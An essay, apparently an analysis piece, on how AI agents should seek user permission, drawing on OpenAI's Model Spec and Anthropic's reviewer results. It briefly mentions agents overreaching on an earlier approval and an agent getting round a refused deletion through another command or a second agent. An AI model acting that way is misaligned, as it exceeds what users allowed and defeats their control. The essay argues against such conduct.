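When a model asks a user to choose, it should state the consequence and whether the user can undo it. Before emptying an inbox, it might ask, "This permanently deletes 340 emails. Archive them instead, so that you can restore them?" Archiving may not do what the user wanted, for instance if the aim was to free up storage, so the model can keep deletion as a plainly labelled alternative.

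A more serious objection is that the model may describe the consequence wrongly, so an ordinary program should supply the facts where it can. Where the model has to infer something, it should say so. Infobae reports an OpenAI example in which a model comparing job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them.

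In another example from the new Spec, reproduced by thezvi, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the earlier order and ask whether to add an allergy note to the new one. It treats both ignoring the allergy and silently adding the note as mistakes. Asking leaves the decision to the user and tells them where the information came from. Thezvi finds the case odd, because pad thai normally contains peanuts, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. That criticism has some force, because the hard part for an agent is choosing which of many facts to mention. Users will pay little attention to a question that lists them all.

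The model also shouldn't steer people towards options that benefit its maker. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI barred models from pursuing revenue for its own sake, and Clubic reports that the current version still has a rule against pushing paid plans on users who are short of money and don't need one. But a company can follow this rule in the text its model writes and still design the buttons around that text to favour a looser permission mode, as Cursor did with its pre-ticked box.

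### How far a "yes" reaches

An approval should cover only what the person was asked about. Anthropic's automated reviewer allowed some overreaching actions because the user had approved a similar action earlier. As Anthropic puts it, "one approval isn't a pattern". Tom's Guide suggests giving a dot a similar instruction about emails, and adds that a budget is a limit on spending, not permission to spend.

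A model can follow this norm and still ask less often. A user with 40 similar files doesn't want 40 prompts, so the model can list all 40 in one question. The user then knows which files the approval covers, which isn't true if the model asks about the first file and assumes the approval covers the rest.

Permission can also cover future actions, but it can lapse when circumstances change. Clubic gives the example of a user who lets an agent pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the agent has to stop, even if the amount is within the limit, because fraudsters posing as suppliers often begin by changing the bank details.

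A refusal should apply more broadly than an approval. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete branches with one command could try another command or give the task to a second agent. According to thezvi, OpenAI now tells its models not to get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. If the user may have objected only to the method, the agent can ask whether a different one is acceptable, but it shouldn't try one without asking.

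Clicking "yes" doesn't prove that a person understood the request. Many students in Machuletz and Böhme's cookie experiment misremembered what they had just agreed to. An agent should therefore still make a backup after a person approves an action, and it should stop if the facts differ from its description, for example if it described 340 emails and finds 3,400.

One could object that this is paternalistic, because adults shouldn't have to defend a decision they have already made. OpenAI allows its models to raise a consequence that the user has overlooked, but not to treat a guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision. If a user has asked for help resisting impulsive orders of sweets and then orders a lava cake, the model should check once and place the order if the user confirms. If the same user orders cupcakes for a child's class, the model shouldn't question the order.

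Thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that. Yan's results give this some support, since participants often approved the kind of overreach they had ruled out minutes earlier. For a user who wants protection from their own hurried clicks, a software rule that takes a minute to change would help more than another question.

### Asking seldom enough to be heard

Suppose that 8 in 1,000 actions are irreversible, roughly as in Anthropic's sample, and that a model asks before 90% of those and 5% of the other 992. It would ask roughly 57 questions, about one in eight of which would concern an irreversible action. If it asked before only 0.5% of the other actions, it would ask roughly 12 questions, and more than half would concern an irreversible action. Asking less often about harmless actions therefore improves the value of the model's questions far more than getting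 slightly better at spotting dangerous ones. Developers who report how often an agent asks before consequential actions should also report how often it asks before trivial ones.

Some of those other questions would be worth asking, because a reversible action may not be what the user wanted. OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world (*Our approach to the Model Spec*). That suggests an agent should guess when a wrong guess would be easy to fix, and otherwise ask.

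The main objection is that the model may misjudge which guesses would do little harm if wrong. In the example above, it also fails to ask before about one irreversible action in ten. Software should require approval for permanent deletions, payments and messages to other people, however confident the model is. The model still has to ask what the user meant, because a rule that matches commands can't detect that "old branches" was ambiguous.
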